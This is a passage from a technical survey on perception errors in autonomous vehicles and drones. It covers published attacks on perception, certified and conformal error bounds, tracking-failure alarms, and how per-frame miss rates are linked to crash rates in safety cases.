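More recent work has again moved tracks into and out of a lane, this time with software that reacts. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), cars share sensor data and one of them sends false data. The victim was a simulated car with a detector, a tracker, a motion predictor and cruise control. The attacker kept each false position within 0.5 metres of the true one to avoid notice.

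This was enough to make a car in the next lane seem to enter the victim's lane, and the victim braked on a clear road. In other runs, the attack made a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. In the worst case, the victim was still driving at 22 kilometres per hour with 0.1 seconds, or about 60 centimetres, left before impact.

A rule that allows position errors of 0.5 metres everywhere is therefore not a correct contract for this car. This is partly because a 30-centimetre error is enough to make a vehicle that blocks the lane by 30 centimetres appear to be outside it. The tracker and the prediction program may also contribute by converting successive position shifts into an estimated sideways speed, but the reported outcome doesn't separate the two causes.

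*FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack that also works outside a simulator, in which a patterned umbrella draws in drones that follow a person by camera. All three commercial drones tested were vulnerable, and some crashed at high speed. The attack keeps the false percepts consistent over time and space as the drone approaches, so each new camera image depends on how far the attack has already drawn the drone in.

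### What simulated drives can show

A simulated collision is strong evidence against a contract if every percept stayed within the allowed sets. Either the contract is wrong or the simulator's physics differ from the motion model in the proof. Researchers can also repeat a simulated drive with a single change to see what that change causes.

Drives without a collision prove much less. Ten runs with no violation are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 26 per cent. Collisions can also be too rare to separate good systems from bad ones. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares methods for choosing which parts of an image a detector should examine, using 465 simulated drives for each method. Counting only collisions that braking could have prevented, the best method had 2 and the others had between 5 and 8, differences that could be due to chance. The methods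 differed more clearly in how often they braked hard unnecessarily, so the study claims to describe braking behaviour, not driving safety.

Simulations with injected errors also can't show how often those errors occur on the road. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, made the errors more realistic by fitting their models to nuScenes data, with separate versions for cameras, lidar and both together. But people drove the cars that recorded nuScenes, so the data may contain few of the errors that perception makes after an earlier mistake has taken the car off its usual course. The model would then leave out the feedback from error to position to next error, which Dean and colleagues bounded with their product G × S.

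### Certified perception in the loop

No one appears to have published an experiment that runs a network with per-frame certificates in a full closed loop. In 2023, Wang and colleagues listed system-level tests of defences with theoretical guarantees as future work. The calculations that combine certificates with filters have therefore not been tested directly in experiments.

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a perception contract. A network estimates from a camera image how well the tyres grip the road. Randomised smoothing with the median gives a certified range for this estimate, and the steering controller receives the whole range instead of a single number. The controller is designed to keep the car near the lane centre for every value in the range. Like a perception contract, the method also allows harmless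 errors. If the network predicts rain on a sunny day, the controller is just more cautious, so a certificate only has to rule out predicting sun on a rainy day.

However, the certified quantity is grip, and the controller uses the car's actual position and heading. A wrong grip estimate can make the car steer badly, but the grip of the road ahead hardly depends on where the car is in its lane. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when errors in estimated position move the car and so change later errors.

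The theorem for numerical estimates also has a gap. It assumes that the estimate from the unaltered image is within β of the true value, and it gives the controller the wider of two ranges, the certified one and the estimate plus or minus β. But during an attack, the car has only the estimate from the altered image. If the original estimate is off by β = 0.1 and the attack shifts it another 0.1 in the same direction, the total error is 0.2. If both ranges extend only 0.1 either way, neither contains the true value. The range needs to extend β + ε either way.

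## Statistical guarantees per frame and over a whole run

A certified range for the road's grip is useful only if it contains the true value, and a certificate can't guarantee that without labelled data. Statistical methods use labelled data to give the controller a set of possible states that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. That probability may apply to one frame, to every frame of a drive or to every drive of a fleet. A method that reaches 95 per cent for one frame can have almost no chance of containing the true state in every frame of a drive.

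### Sets learned from examples

Sun and colleagues learned an inverse contract for a small drone that had to land on a pad in a laboratory. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position and speed, but not the pad's position. The drone's camera photographed a printed marker on the pad, similar to a QR code, and standard software calculated the pad's position from the picture. Most of the error arose because the camera and the motion-capture system ran on separate clocks. At 1 metre per second, a picture that is 50 milliseconds old shifts the estimate by 5 centimetres, and the direction of the shift stays the same until the drone changes direction.

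The contract is a small neural network. From the drone's state and the estimated pad position, it calculates the centre c and the shape matrix C of an ellipsoid, which contains all positions y with

‖C(y − c)‖ ≤ 1

The training loss for an example with true position y has two parts:

max( 0, 1 + (‖C(y − c)‖ − 1)/m ) − λ × log |CᵀC|

The first part penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position or contain it by less than a margin m. The second part penalises large ellipsoids, because otherwise the network could always return one the size of the room.

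The team trained the network on 5,000 measurements from planned flights, then tested it by flying the drone by hand. The true position lay outside the ellipsoid in 0.19 per cent of the test measurements. The team mentions about 300 measurements, but one miss in 300 would be 0.33 per cent, so the test set was probably larger. When a larger image buffer delayed the pictures, the share of misses rose in steps to 11 per cent. The contract therefore holds only when the delay is roughly the same as in the training data.

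Sun and colleagues also proved a bound on the miss rate for new data, but it is probably too loose to help here. One of its terms is

(12 × L/m) × √(p/N)

where p is the number of network parameters, N the number of training samples and L a measure of how strongly the ellipsoid reacts to the parameters. With about 11,000 parameters and 5,000 samples, the root is 1.5, so the bound exceeds 100 per cent unless L/m is below 0.06. The theorem also requires independent samples, which successive measurements from one flight are not.

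To land safely, the drone had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 high above the pad. If the ellipsoid fitted into a box of that size, the drone flew there and landed. If not, it flew to the ellipsoid's surface and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials. When the team replaced the learned ellipsoid with a tiny one around each estimate, so that the drone always trusted its first measurement, nine of ten landings failed. The team didn't test a simpler rule, such as always measuring again from close up, which might have worked too.

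The landing rule also makes the 0.19 per cent a weaker guide to safety, because the drone acts only on small ellipsoids while the percentage is an average over ellipsoids of all sizes. If the network is sometimes overconfident, misses will be more common among the small ones.

### What a car can do with the set

A car in traffic can't always stop and measure again. Miao and colleagues therefore let the controller act on the riskiest state in the set, which made 33 of 45 previously unsafe cruise-control scenarios safe. They obtained the set from a *Bayesian neural network*, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. The software samples the weights several times and runs the network with each sample. The resulting states form the set, which is wide where the network's uncertainty is high. They trained the network on 5,000 pairs of percepts and true states from three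 hours of simulated driving.

The risk of a state is the largest of three weighted terms, which grow as the car gets closer to the vehicle ahead, to the edge of the lane or to a heading at right angles to the road. The safety theorem assumes that a command that is safe for one state is also safe for every less risky state. This is plausible for the distance to the vehicle ahead, because braking that is hard enough at 20 metres is also hard enough at 25, but it can fail for the position in the lane. If the set contains positions from 1 metre left of the lane centre to 0.9 metres right of it, the riskiest position is on the left, so the controller steers right, which is the wrong direction if the car is actually on the right.

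With the correction, the drives took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception, and never more than 5.2 per cent longer.

True states outside the sets may not fully explain the 12 remaining failures. In other test data, 8.8 per cent of the true states lay outside, so a drive of 280 steps would contain about 25 such states on average, and many successful drives probably contained some too. The steering method also mattered. With three different methods, the car failed in 0, 3 and 9 of the same 15 bad-weather scenarios. The training data may be another cause, because they came from a controller that drove safely and so gave the network few examples of the positions a car reaches once it starts to go wrong.

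In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022), Sun, Musavi and colleagues trained the controller to be safe for every state in the set, not just the riskiest. They built the set with a *Gaussian process*, a regression method that predicts a normal distribution for each input, which is wide where training examples are scarce or inconsistent. They used it to predict the perception error from the percept, and their set was the ellipsoid that contains the true state with 95 per cent probability.

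A program then trained two networks together, a controller and a control barrier function. It drew 10,000 percepts, picked 32 states from each percept's ellipsoid, and penalised the networks wherever the barrier condition failed. If failures remained after training, the program collected more perception samples where they occurred and started again, for up to six rounds. Perception data therefore accumulate where the controller needs accuracy, mostly near the edge of the safe set.

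The team tested three simulated systems, including a car that kept its lane by camera. Each run lasted 10 seconds and started where the system would leave its safe set within a second if the controller did nothing. Controllers that treated the percept as true left the safe set in 58, 85 and 61 per cent of runs. The new controllers left it less often. With the same number of samples, collecting them where training had failed worked better than spreading them evenly.

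In one of these systems, the perceived heading was wrong by up to a radian, but the error was a fixed function of the car's position, which the controller knew. The Gaussian process could therefore learn the error and subtract it. An error from glare, which the percept may not reveal, can't be subtracted and only widens the set. The researchers also caution that the 95 per cent applies to each state separately, and that a guarantee for whole trajectories would need further theory.

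### Conformal prediction

The Gaussian process assumes normally distributed errors. *Conformal prediction* gives an error bound without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose an engineer measures the error of a lane estimate in nine test images, in centimetres, and sorts the results:

3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 15, 22

A tenth image arrives from the same source. If nothing distinguishes it from the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The probability that its error is the largest is therefore 1 in 10, so the error is at most 22 centimetres with a probability of at least 90 per cent. For a probability of at least 80 per cent, the engineer can use the second-largest value, 15 centimetres, as the bound.

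In general, with N measured errors and an allowed failure probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With a target of 95 per cent and only nine errors, k is 10. There is no tenth error, so the method gives no finite bound. A finite bound needs at least 19 errors for 95 per cent and 999 for 99.9 per cent.

The argument requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the ten values is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but errors on successive video frames usually are not.

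The 90 per cent is also an average over the choice of the nine images. There is a 13 per cent chance (0.8⁹) that all nine errors lie below the 80th percentile of the network's errors, in which case the bound covers fewer than 80 per cent of new images. With 999 images, the coverage is almost certainly between 87 and 93 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality, which Hsieh and colleagues used for conformance, gives the confidence in the sample separately from the share of images covered.

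### One frame, one run, every run

An engineer can make three different claims about an error bound.

- *Frame coverage*: the bound holds in a given frame.
- *Run coverage*: the bound holds in every frame of a given run.
- *Fleet coverage*: the bound holds in every frame of every run.

The *union bound* connects the per-frame and whole-run guarantees. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With 100 frames and frame coverage of 99 per cent, the probability of a miss somewhere in the run is at most 100 × 1 per cent, or 100 per cent, so the bound guarantees nothing. The table shows how many runs are free of misses for three networks that all have a frame coverage of 99 per cent.

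| How the misses are distributed | Runs without a miss |
|---|---|
| Exactly one in every run, at a random frame | 0% |
| Independent from frame to frame | 37% |
| One run in 100 misses in every frame, the others never | 99% |

Correlated misses raise run coverage, but the few bad runs are much worse, because a filter can't average out an error that lasts.

The union bound can also guarantee coverage over a whole run if the engineer requires higher coverage on each frame. For 95 per cent coverage over 100 frames, each frame needs 99.95 per cent coverage, and conformal prediction then needs at least 1,999 calibration runs. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that such bounds become too cautious for practical use as runs get longer.

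The alternative is to treat a whole run as one sample. The engineer records nine drives and sorts the worst error from each. If these nine numbers are the same as in the list above, the error stays within 22 centimetres in every frame of a tenth drive with at least 90 per cent probability. For 95 per cent, 19 drives are enough, however many frames each contains. The errors within a drive may be correlated in any way, because only the drives have to be exchangeable.

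A run-wide bound ε can go into the worst-case formula for a linear filter, ε × Σ|w|, and the result holds for the whole run with the same probability. The engineer can also skip the formula and use the filter's worst output error in each drive, which includes any cancellation or accumulation that occurs. The same method works for any number that summarises a drive, such as the longest gap in detecting the car ahead, which a tracker's contract has to limit.

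The drawback is that one bad frame determines the number for the whole drive. Geng and colleagues describe an earlier method by Cleaveland and colleagues that reduces this effect by giving less weight to errors at time steps where errors are usually large.

Fleet coverage is much harder to obtain. If run coverage is 95 per cent, the bound may fail in 50 of 1,000 drives on average. For the bound to hold in all 1,000 with 95 per cent probability, the allowed failure probability per drive falls to 0.005 per cent, which requires 19,999 calibration drives. This number grows in proportion to the fleet's future mileage, so no finite set of recordings can cover an unlimited number of drives.

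### When the controller changes the pictures

Calibration drives are exchangeable with a new drive only if the same process produces them all, with the same controller and the same mix of starting points and conditions. This condition easily fails in a closed loop. Suppose the calibration drives used a cautious controller that stayed near the lane centre, and the worst error was 10 centimetres. If the engineer relies on this small error and lets the car cut corners, the camera views the road from new positions, where the error may be 30 centimetres. The bound from the calibration drives is guaranteed only for the cautious controller.

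The learned sets have this problem too. Sun and colleagues trained the drone's contract on planned flights, but during a landing the drone chose its own route, partly based on the contract's ellipsoids. Ten successful landings are evidence that this difference did little harm here, but the measured miss rate of 0.19 per cent strictly applies only to flights like the test flights.

One repair is to calibrate again with the finished controller. The guarantee holds if the new bound is no larger than the one the controller was designed for. Otherwise, the engineer has to change the controller and record new drives. Each attempt adds its own allowance for error, so five attempts at 1 per cent each can bring the total to 5 per cent.

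Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, avoid the problem by keeping the controller fixed. They record all calibration runs with the controller they want to verify, and use the bound only to prove that this controller is safe. They leave calibration with a different controller to future work.

### Bounds that depend on the state

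A single bound for the whole run is wasteful if perception is accurate almost everywhere and poor in a few places. Waite and colleagues give the example of motion blur, which gets worse at higher speed. They therefore divide the states into M regions and calculate a bound for each:

1. For every calibration run, find the largest error that occurred in the region.
2. Apply conformal prediction to these numbers, with an allowed failure probability of α/M.
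3. Use the result as the error bound for every state in the region.

All M bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α, by the union bound over the regions. A verification tool then computes the reachable sets for any sequence of errors within the bounds. The vehicle therefore stays inside these sets with probability at least 1 − α. Errors may depend on earlier errors, because the guarantee covers complete runs.

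The number of calibration runs needed depends on how the engineer divides α. The table shows the minimum for 95 per cent coverage of a run of 100 frames.

| Division of the 5 per cent | Bound can vary with | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 frames | time | 1,999 |
| Over 5 regions | state | 99 |
| No division | nothing | 19 |

Using more regions makes each bound fit better, but each region then needs higher coverage, which raises the bounds again. Waite and colleagues use an optimisation program to choose the boundaries between regions. One of their criteria gives more weight to regions that the vehicle visits often. The other also gives more weight to early time steps, because early errors have longer to grow. The weight falls by a tenth at every step, so an error at step 20 has 12 per cent of the weight of an error at the start. Engineers using this method should choose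 the regions and calculate the bounds on separate runs. Otherwise the regions fit the calibration data better than new data, and the calibration runs and new runs are no longer exchangeable.

Geng and colleagues extended the method to regions in two dimensions and to unequal shares of α. When a reachable set straddles a boundary between regions, the tool has to follow both parts with different error bounds, and the number of branches can multiply at every step. Their program merges branches that overlap, which saves time but makes the sets larger. They applied the method to the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to gain momentum to climb a hill, and to a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses its surroundings by lidar. In both cases, they report much smaller reachable sets than with bounds that vary over time.

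The guarantee limits the share of runs in which the bound fails, so it is weak for places that few runs enter. Suppose one drive in 200 passes a tunnel exit where the camera fails completely. Even if the bound is always wrong there, those errors affect only 0.5 per cent of drives, which is within an allowance of 1 per cent. An engineer who needs safety at that exit has to record drives that all pass it.

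### When conditions change

Conformal prediction uses one probability to cover both chance in the calibration sample and chance in the next run. Peper and colleagues treat these two uncertainties separately. They build their range of error models by dividing the states into tiles and using samples from each tile to estimate a range for the probability of every perception error. Their guarantee has the form "with 95 per cent confidence in the data, at least 69 per cent of runs are safe".

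The 69 per cent comes from a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, given noisy estimates of where the target is. The team took 200 estimates in each of 576 tiles. The proved lower bound on the probability of success was 0.69 from the furthest starting point and 0.84 from one close to the target. All 4,000 simulated runs under similar conditions succeeded, so the bound was cautious. It also depended heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, the safety probability was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide and 0.9998 with tiles half as wide.

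The algorithm as written applies its 95 per cent confidence to each tile separately, as Hsieh and colleagues did with their cells, so on average up to 29 of the 576 tiles could have wrong ranges.

To check a new environment, the researchers collected 1,000 runs there and calculated, for each tile, the probability that the model still fits. The median over all tiles was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four unchanged environments and 0 in ten changed ones. The separation is clear, but the changes were large. The vehicle only had to come within 2 units of the target, while the changes added a constant offset of 2.45 to 3.0 units to the estimates and caused between 50 and 97 per cent of the runs to fail. The researchers left out smaller offsets because they could not tell whether those environments were still within the model.

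Taking the median also weakens the guarantee, which strictly requires the lowest value over all tiles. Up to half the tiles can have no fit without lowering the median to 0. For a car, the tiles with a poor fit may be the ones near the obstacle.

The check compares errors tile by tile and ignores their order, so it can miss a change in correlation. Suppose that in the old environment each estimate is off by 1 unit, left or right at random in every frame. In the new one, the direction is chosen at random once per run and stays fixed. Each tile has the same error distribution in both environments, so the model appears to fit perfectly, but a filter can average out only the old errors.

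The mountain car was harder to verify. The team reports proving a success probability of 0.9991 from a start where the car is already near its top speed and could reach the goal in four steps. It also says that larger problems produce models too big for the checker.

### An alarm for a lost track

All the guarantees so far come from data recorded before the drive. During a drive, software can also check for signs that a tracker has gone wrong. An alarm that checks each frame separately has the same problem as frame coverage, because small error rates per frame add up over a run. If the alarm gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of frames, independently, a 20-second video at 30 frames per second has a 0.2 per cent chance of having none.

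Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, limit the false alarms over a whole video. Their method works like a gambler who bets that the tracker is failing. The gambler starts with a capital of 1. In every frame, the software measures the tracking quality q, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the capital by

1 + b × (τ − q)

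where τ is the lowest acceptable quality and b is the stake. If the quality is below τ, the capital grows. The software raises an alarm when it reaches 10.

If the tracker works properly, the expected quality in every frame is at least τ, whatever happened in earlier frames, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever grows tenfold is then at most 1 in 10. This limit holds over the whole video, however long it is and however the frames are correlated. The stake may change from frame to frame as long as it depends only on earlier frames, and the software raises it when recent quality has been poor.

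In the main experiments, q measured how well the tracker's box matched the true box around the object, and τ was 0.55. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes of the same size that touch side by side score 0.5. If a tracker jumps from one car to another directly beside it, the capital therefore grows by less than 5 per cent per frame even at the maximum stake, and the alarm takes 52 frames, or 1.7 seconds at 30 frames per second. If the cars are one box width apart, the alarm takes 13 frames.

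Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested two trackers on 50 videos from each of four public collections, and repeated each video 50 times with slight random noise. They counted a failure when the quality stayed below τ for two seconds, and treated an alarm as false if it came before that period began. The share of false alarms never exceeded 10 per cent. The table gives the delay from failure to alarm, averaged over both trackers and two rules for setting the stake.

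| Videos | Frames per second | Delay in frames | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB-100 | 30 | 26–45 | 0.9–1.5 |
| TrackingNet | 30 | 35–57 | 1.2–1.9 |
| GOT-10k | 10 | 21–28 | 2.1–2.8 |
| LaSOT | 30 | 102–178 | 3.4–5.9 |

The delays are longest in LaSOT, probably because its objects move slowly and the quality declines gradually. All the delays are too long for emergency braking. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 18 metres in 0.9 seconds, and the braking contract has a buffer of 5 metres. The alarm would be more useful for handing control to a fallback system before the next dangerous situation.

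The true box is also unknown on the road, so the researchers tried measures of the tracker's confidence, such as how closely the best match in the picture resembles the object. In a video of sheep, the tracker lost the sheep it was following, but its confidence stayed high, and the version of the test based on this measure never raised an alarm. Confidence would probably stay just as high if a tracker switched to a similar car. The limit on false alarms still holds in such cases, but a safety case needs a limit on failures without an alarm, which the test does not provide.

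On a test track, where sensors record the true state, an engineer could apply the same method to a perception contract. Let q be 1 if the percept lies in the contract's set and 0 if not, and let τ be 0.99. The method then tests the hypothesis that the next percept conforms with a probability of at least 99 per cent, given everything before it. A network that misses each frame independently with a probability of 1 per cent satisfies this hypothesis, but a network with the same average whose misses come in long runs violates it, because after one miss another is likely. At the maximum stake, each miss multiplies the capital by 1.5, so six misses in a row from the start raise the alarm.

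## Driving records and safety cases for perception in road vehicles

Engineers test a detector on frames or recorded drives, but a regulator wants to know how often the car will crash. A *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe, has to connect the test results to the crash rate. For perception, the hardest part is getting from errors in single frames to the sequences of errors that cause crashes.

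### What the standards leave open

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW argued for the safety of its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away. Three standards cover parts of the problem:

- ISO 26262 deals with faults in hardware and software and expects developers to correct every error they find. Perception can't meet that expectation. If a rule requires the car to locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre, enough testing will always turn up a violation.
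- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault, for instance because fog weakens a sensor. For cars that drive unsupervised, it suggests that developers turn the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance figures for each component. Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this.
- ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in vehicles, takes it for granted that these figures exist.

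Werling and colleagues had a reason to stress the gaps because they were presenting their own framework. But *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) had already reported the same gap in published safety cases. One case included a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles and a claim that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images, but it did not show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

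The gap matters less when a driver supervises the car. If a lane-keeping assistant lets the car drift gently out of its lane once in 1,000 hours, the driver will usually correct it, and a developer can confirm that rate by road testing. Without a driver, the acceptable failure rates are far too low to measure this way.

### From crashes down to missed frames

Salay and colleagues wrote a template for the missing part of the argument. It starts from a limit on the probability that a crash caused by perception occurs in a randomly chosen frame of driving, and breaks this limit down in four steps.

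1. *Divide the limit among hazardous misperception patterns.* Each pattern combines a driving situation, such as a stopped car ahead, with the sequences of perception errors that would lead to a crash in it. Part of the limit goes to crashes that nobody listed. An American list of pre-crash scenarios covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes of light vehicles, so the remainder could start from 0.6 per cent, if automated cars crash in the same ways as people.
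2. *Split each pattern into three factors.* These are how often the situation occurs, how probable the errors are in it, and how probable a crash is once they occur. The engineer also has to show that no crash happens without these errors.
3. *Separate the conditions that affect only perception*, such as rain or a crowded street, and estimate the probability of the errors in each.
4. *Go from sequences to frames.* The template defines *frame patterns*, such as "misses a car within 20 metres", which engineers can count on test images. A formula, the *linking expression*, converts the frame rates into the probability of a dangerous sequence.

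This amounts to a perception contract over sequences of frames, and perception may violate the contract with a small probability. The claim that no crash happens without the listed errors serves as correctness, and the limit on the probability of these errors replaces conformance. If the developer retrains the network, they only have to remeasure the per-frame error rates.

Salay and colleagues analysed one pattern of missed detections for a simulated city car approaching a stopped car at 40 kilometres per hour. Its detector, PointPillars, finds vehicles in lidar data ten times a second. The car starts to brake gently 35 metres away and takes 55 frames to stop 4 metres short. If the detector misses the stopped car nine times in a row, the tracker drops it, and the moving car stops braking and may accelerate. Using physics and simulation, the researchers found that losing braking is most dangerous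 about 20 metres from the stopped car, where 0.48 seconds without braking, or five frames, makes a collision unavoidable.

A crash therefore takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses. To be cautious, Salay and colleagues counted any 14 misses among the 55 frames as a crash, consecutive or not. But their count assumes that the tracker accepts the car again at its first new detection. If the tracker waits for three detections, braking is delayed two more frames, so 12 misses are enough.

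They measured the miss rate on KITTI, a set of recordings from the German city of Karlsruhe. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary images and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. With a margin for sampling error, the rates p are 6.7 and 11.0 per cent. The linking expression is

probability of 14 or more misses = Σ (55 choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55−k), for k from 14 to 55

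This gives 0.0000115 for ordinary scenes and 0.00206 for crowded ones. Weighted by how common each type of scene is, the probability of a dangerous sequence is at most 0.0001 per approach. Crowded scenes account for nine tenths of this bound, although the detector did slightly better in them, because a sample of only 67 crowded images leaves a wide margin of error. If the rate of 4.5 per cent had come from 1,479 crowded images, the bound would be about nine times lower. For this detector, collecting more crowded images would improve the safety case more than retraining would.

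The last factor is exposure. Salay and colleagues assumed a junction every 500 metres, with a stopped car at each one. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so 0.22 per cent of frames come at the end of such an approach. The final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, this allows one collision every 126 hours from this hazard alone.

### The step where correlation enters

The linking expression treats the 55 frames as independent trials. Every other step of the template holds whether or not misses are correlated, so the safety case's assumption about correlation comes only from this expression.

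Salay and colleagues say that the right formula depends on the cause of the errors. They argue that errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent, because the drops or flakes change from frame to frame, but that errors caused by a car's reflective paint can't, because the paint is the same in every frame. They acknowledge that their own formula fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it.

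A small measurement suggests how strongly misses in consecutive frames can be correlated. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings published by Lyft and found three dangerous misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. So 14 of the 17 missed frames, or 82 per cent, were followed by another miss. If the misses had been independent, the share would have been under 0.1 per cent.

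The table shows what different assumptions do to the stopped-car example. The detector misses 6.7 per cent of frames in every row.

| How the misses are distributed | Approaches with 14 or more misses |
|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 1 in 87,000 |
| One car in 100 missed in every frame, the others independently | 1 in 100 |
| Each miss followed by another with probability 0.82 | 1 in 15 |
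| Worst possible distribution | 1 in 4 |

The last row uses only the average. At a miss rate of 6.7 per cent, the mean number of misses per approach is 3.7, so at most 3.7/14 of the approaches can contain 14 or more misses. Without an assumption about correlation, per-frame miss rates can't give a tighter bound. Three events are too few to estimate the persistence of misses well, and they come from other streets and from data at 5 frames a second instead of 10. But the error in the linking expression could clearly be a factor of thousands.

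An engineer can avoid the expression by counting whole approaches instead of frames, as some conformal methods do by treating each run as one sample. To show at 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 approach in 87,000 contains 14 misses, the car would have to make about 260,000 approaches, none of them with 14 misses. With a junction every 500 metres, this takes roughly 3,300 hours of city driving, which is a lot for a university but not for a developer with a test fleet. The drives would also have to include unusual cars about as often as they appear in real traffic.

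*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies the template to a camera detector, YOLOv5, in the same stopped-car scenario. It also assumes that the tracker drops a car after nine straight misses and that five more lead to a crash, but leaves out the linking expression. Its safety case uses the share of images with an error, 23 per cent, as the probability of a dangerous sequence. That is correct only if the detector either misses a car for the whole approach or never misses it. With independent misses at the same rate, about 40 per cent of approaches would contain 14 misses, so 23 per cent isn't a cautious bound either.

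Their result is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, which allows 18 collisions an hour at ten frames a second. The 23 per cent probably counts missed objects anywhere in the picture, because only about half a per cent of the validation images contained a dangerous miss. The choice of formula matters even more at half a per cent. If the detector misses an object in either every frame of an approach or none, 1 approach in 200 ends in a crash. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of a crash is 2 × 10⁻²⁰ per approach.

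The study's main purpose was to develop a monitor that learns in which conditions the detector is unreliable. The monitor sorted the training images into ten groups by weather, place, time of day and image quality, and the researchers excluded two of the groups from the operational design domain. The remaining conditions included only about a dozen dangerous misses. The monitor caught none of these misses and needlessly rejected 3 per cent of the images. A neural network trained for the same task caught most of the misses but needlessly rejected 77 per cent of the images.

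### Error rates and dangerous situations

Oboril and colleagues, who work at Intel and Mobileye, proposed a simpler model. A collision needs a perception error and a situation in which that error is dangerous, so

collisions per hour = errors per hour × probability of a dangerous situation

The second factor comes from HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. A situation counts as dangerous if the car ahead is braking, or if the gap to it could close within five seconds.

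| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 | 12.6% | 11.5% |

The weighted average is 19.9 per cent, so about one dangerous miss in five leads to a collision. If collisions are to be 10⁶ hours apart on average, perception may make at most 10⁻⁶/0.199 = 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ errors per hour. Oboril and colleagues round this to a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁵ errors per hour. By comparison, German accident statistics give one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 1.3 × 10⁵ hours of motorway driving.

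The full model adds up this product for misses and false alarms, but the motorway calculation covers only missed vehicles, because false alarms mattered much less on these roads. Even if a false alarm makes the car brake hard for a second at 130 kilometres per hour, severe injuries are likely only if the next car follows less than 20 metres behind.

The formula assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. If they aren't, it should use the probability of a dangerous situation *given an error*. That probability is at most 1, so on these motorways the assumption can understate the collision rate by at most a factor of five. In the worst case, the requirement tightens from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ errors per hour. The assumption probably does understate the rate somewhat, because a miss counts as an error only if the car ahead is closer than the safe distance, and cars that close are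 also more likely to be in a dangerous situation.

The factor is so small only because dangerous situations are common under this broad definition, and it can be much larger for rare ones. Werling and colleagues describe a car stopped between two lanes of a motorway. The vehicle ahead steers round it, and the automated car suddenly has it in front. If this happens once every 50 hours, as they assume, and lasts ten seconds, a car spends 0.006 per cent of its time in this situation, and correlation could multiply the collision rate by up to 18,000. The increase would probably be considerable, because the vehicle ahead hides the stopped car until the last moment and so causes late detections.

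The duration of a miss is another problem. In the Lyft recordings, Oboril and colleagues counted every missed frame as a separate error, which gives 12.1 errors per hour and, with the motorway probabilities, one collision every 25 minutes. Counting the three misses as three errors, however many frames each lasted, gives 2.1 errors per hour and one collision every 2.3 hours. These figures describe a research detector on city streets, not a commercial system. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats one miss of 500 frames like 100 misses of 5 frames, and plan to include duration.

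Counting events instead of frames is not enough to correct this, because the formula multiplies the rate at which errors begin by the probability that the situation is already dangerous. It leaves out errors that begin on an empty road and last until the car catches up with a slower one. If errors last 30 seconds on average and dangerous situations 5 seconds, the two coincide seven times as often as the formula predicts, even if they are independent.

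*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models another dependence, between perception and the software that decides how to drive. In some of its simulated cases, the driving software fails once in a million hazards when perception detects the hazard in time, and once in a thousand when it doesn't. The paper concludes that the driving software's own failure rate has the dominant effect on safety, because perception failures are rare. With these figures, that conclusion holds only if perception fails for fewer than 1 hazard in 1,000, and the detectors in the studies above miss far more.

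### Redundant sensors

To show by driving, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a developer needs 600,000 hours without an error. Most developers therefore combine several sensors and argue that they rarely fail together. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) made this argument for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of rules for safe distances and proper responses.

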